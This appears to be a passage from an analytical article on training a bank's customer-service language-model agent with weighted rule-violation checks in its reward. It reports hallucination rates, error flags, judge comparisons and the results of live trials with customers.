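Stoianov and colleagues first handled such cases with what they call a gate, in which a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for following the rulebook and the reward was multiplied by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is that score. They later replaced g with specific checks. Support-quality assessors commented on 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned the recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept the ten that flagged the agent in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than they flagged operators. Each check has a weight between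 0.1 and 0.5, with the highest for breaking a mandatory rule or disclosing restricted information.

The severity v is the sum of the weights of the triggered checks and a penalty of up to 0.15 for missing the customer's intent, up to a maximum of 1. The new factor is 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v). If the answer with a core score of 0.585 also earns the full retrieval bonus of 0.18, its total is 0.765. One violation with a weight of 0.5 makes the factor 0.7, which lowers the total to about 0.54.

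All the variants below include the retrieval bonus.

| Core | Factor | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Requests answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | None | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| F1 | Rulebook score | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| p(0.3 + 0.7c) | Rulebook score | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| p(0.3 + 0.7c) | Weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| p(0.3 + 0.7c) | Weighted checks, plus a penalty for long or malformed output | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

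The weighted checks improved all three measures at once, which no earlier change had done. The rulebook gate was also soft, so this result does not show a soft penalty beating a hard rejection. Under either factor, an answer with the worst possible violations keeps 40% of its reward. Excluding the retrieval bonus, a complete and precise answer that breaks every rule scores 0.40, more than the 0.30 for a precise, compliant answer with no coverage.

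The rules changed in content as well as form. The new checks cover complaints that the rulebook did not, such as excessive detail and clumsy delivery of bad news. The factor also now includes a penalty for missing the customer's intent, which is nearly the same thing that the intent-match measure tests, so this penalty probably accounts for part of the ten-point gain. Stoianov and colleagues did not measure the effect of any single check.

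They also did not test a version that gives zero reward to any answer with a violation. Such a test looks feasible. The untrained model's answers were flagged 68.6% of the time, so if errors were independent, all eight answers in a training group would be flagged only about 5% of the time. The other groups would still provide a training signal.

A second customer-service system gives a cleaner test of one soft penalty. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent at ByteDance on the sum of several rewards, including a fixed deduction for hallucination. When they removed only that deduction, the hallucination rate rose from 19.7% to 32.7%, while dialogue quality rose only slightly, from 4.03 to 4.07 out of 5. They did not try a hard rejection in its place either.

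### The errors that remained

The kinds of flags show what the training changed. An answer can have more than one.

| Flag | Supervised training on filtered conversations | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information from outside the evidence | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Distorted evidence | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Contradicted evidence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Broken response rule | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Any flag | 13.6% | 8.6% |

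Information from outside the evidence, the category closest to unsupported entities, almost disappeared, but distortions hardly fell. In a made-up example from Stoianov and colleagues, the agent retrieves the rule that a status updates within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. Comparing entities would not catch this mistake, because "96 hours" is in the evidence.

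The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 also supplied the scores during training, so the researchers had three other models re-judge the answers. Kimi K3, from a different developer, flagged 4.5% of the supervised agent's answers and 1.5% of the final agent's. All four judges flagged the final agent's answers less often. On 500 later conversations not used to choose the reward, GPT-5.5 flagged 11.2% of the supervised agent's answers and 7.1% of the final agent's.

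Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the customer records are private. That limitation matters in this field because Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality and could not fully reproduce any of them.

### Results with live customers

The researchers ran a nine-day trial that randomly assigned about 3,800 customers to each of five systems. Assessors then reviewed 800 conversations from each of the three trained agents, without knowing which agent had produced them. They counted an error as critical if they judged it serious under a fixed set of criteria.

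| System | Closed without an operator | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Old scripted bot | 63.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | – |
| Supervised training | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Reward for matching operators' style | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final reward | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The assessors also found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the supervised agent's answers and 0.6% of those from the agent trained with the final reward. This is stronger evidence than the offline rates because people judged the answers, which came from ordinary traffic.

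The final agent did better with customers than the supervised agent, although its offline intent match was lower (71.5% against 80.4%). Intent match gives credit for a well-judged handoff, which leaves the work to an operator. The number of text answers without a flag per 100 offline requests, about 81 for the final agent and about 52 for the supervised agent, fits their order in the live trial better. The agent trained with the style reward also shows that offline measures of helpfulness can mislead. It matched templates of good operator answers more closely than the final agent did and had a slightly higher intent match, but it closed the fewest conversations of the three.

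A second trial compared the final agent with the old bot for eight days, with over 17,000 conversations on each side. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operators spent 30.4% less time per customer. Some closed conversations leave the problem unsolved, but fewer customers came back within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%). Average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 4.38 against 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. Assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of the 722 segments they reviewed, below the bank's limit of 5%.

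This trial compared a whole new system, including the improved knowledge base and new tools, with a scripted one, so the 17.5-point gain can't be credited to the reward. GPT-5.5, which had none of this training, closed slightly more conversations than the final agent in the first trial. The bank preferred its own model partly to control costs and avoid depending on an outside provider.

The agent remained in service after the trial. In four full weeks of monitoring, it closed between 84% and 88% of conversations without an operator. Assessors recorded an error, critical or not, in 12.07% of the 13,615 consultations they reviewed during the first 25 days.
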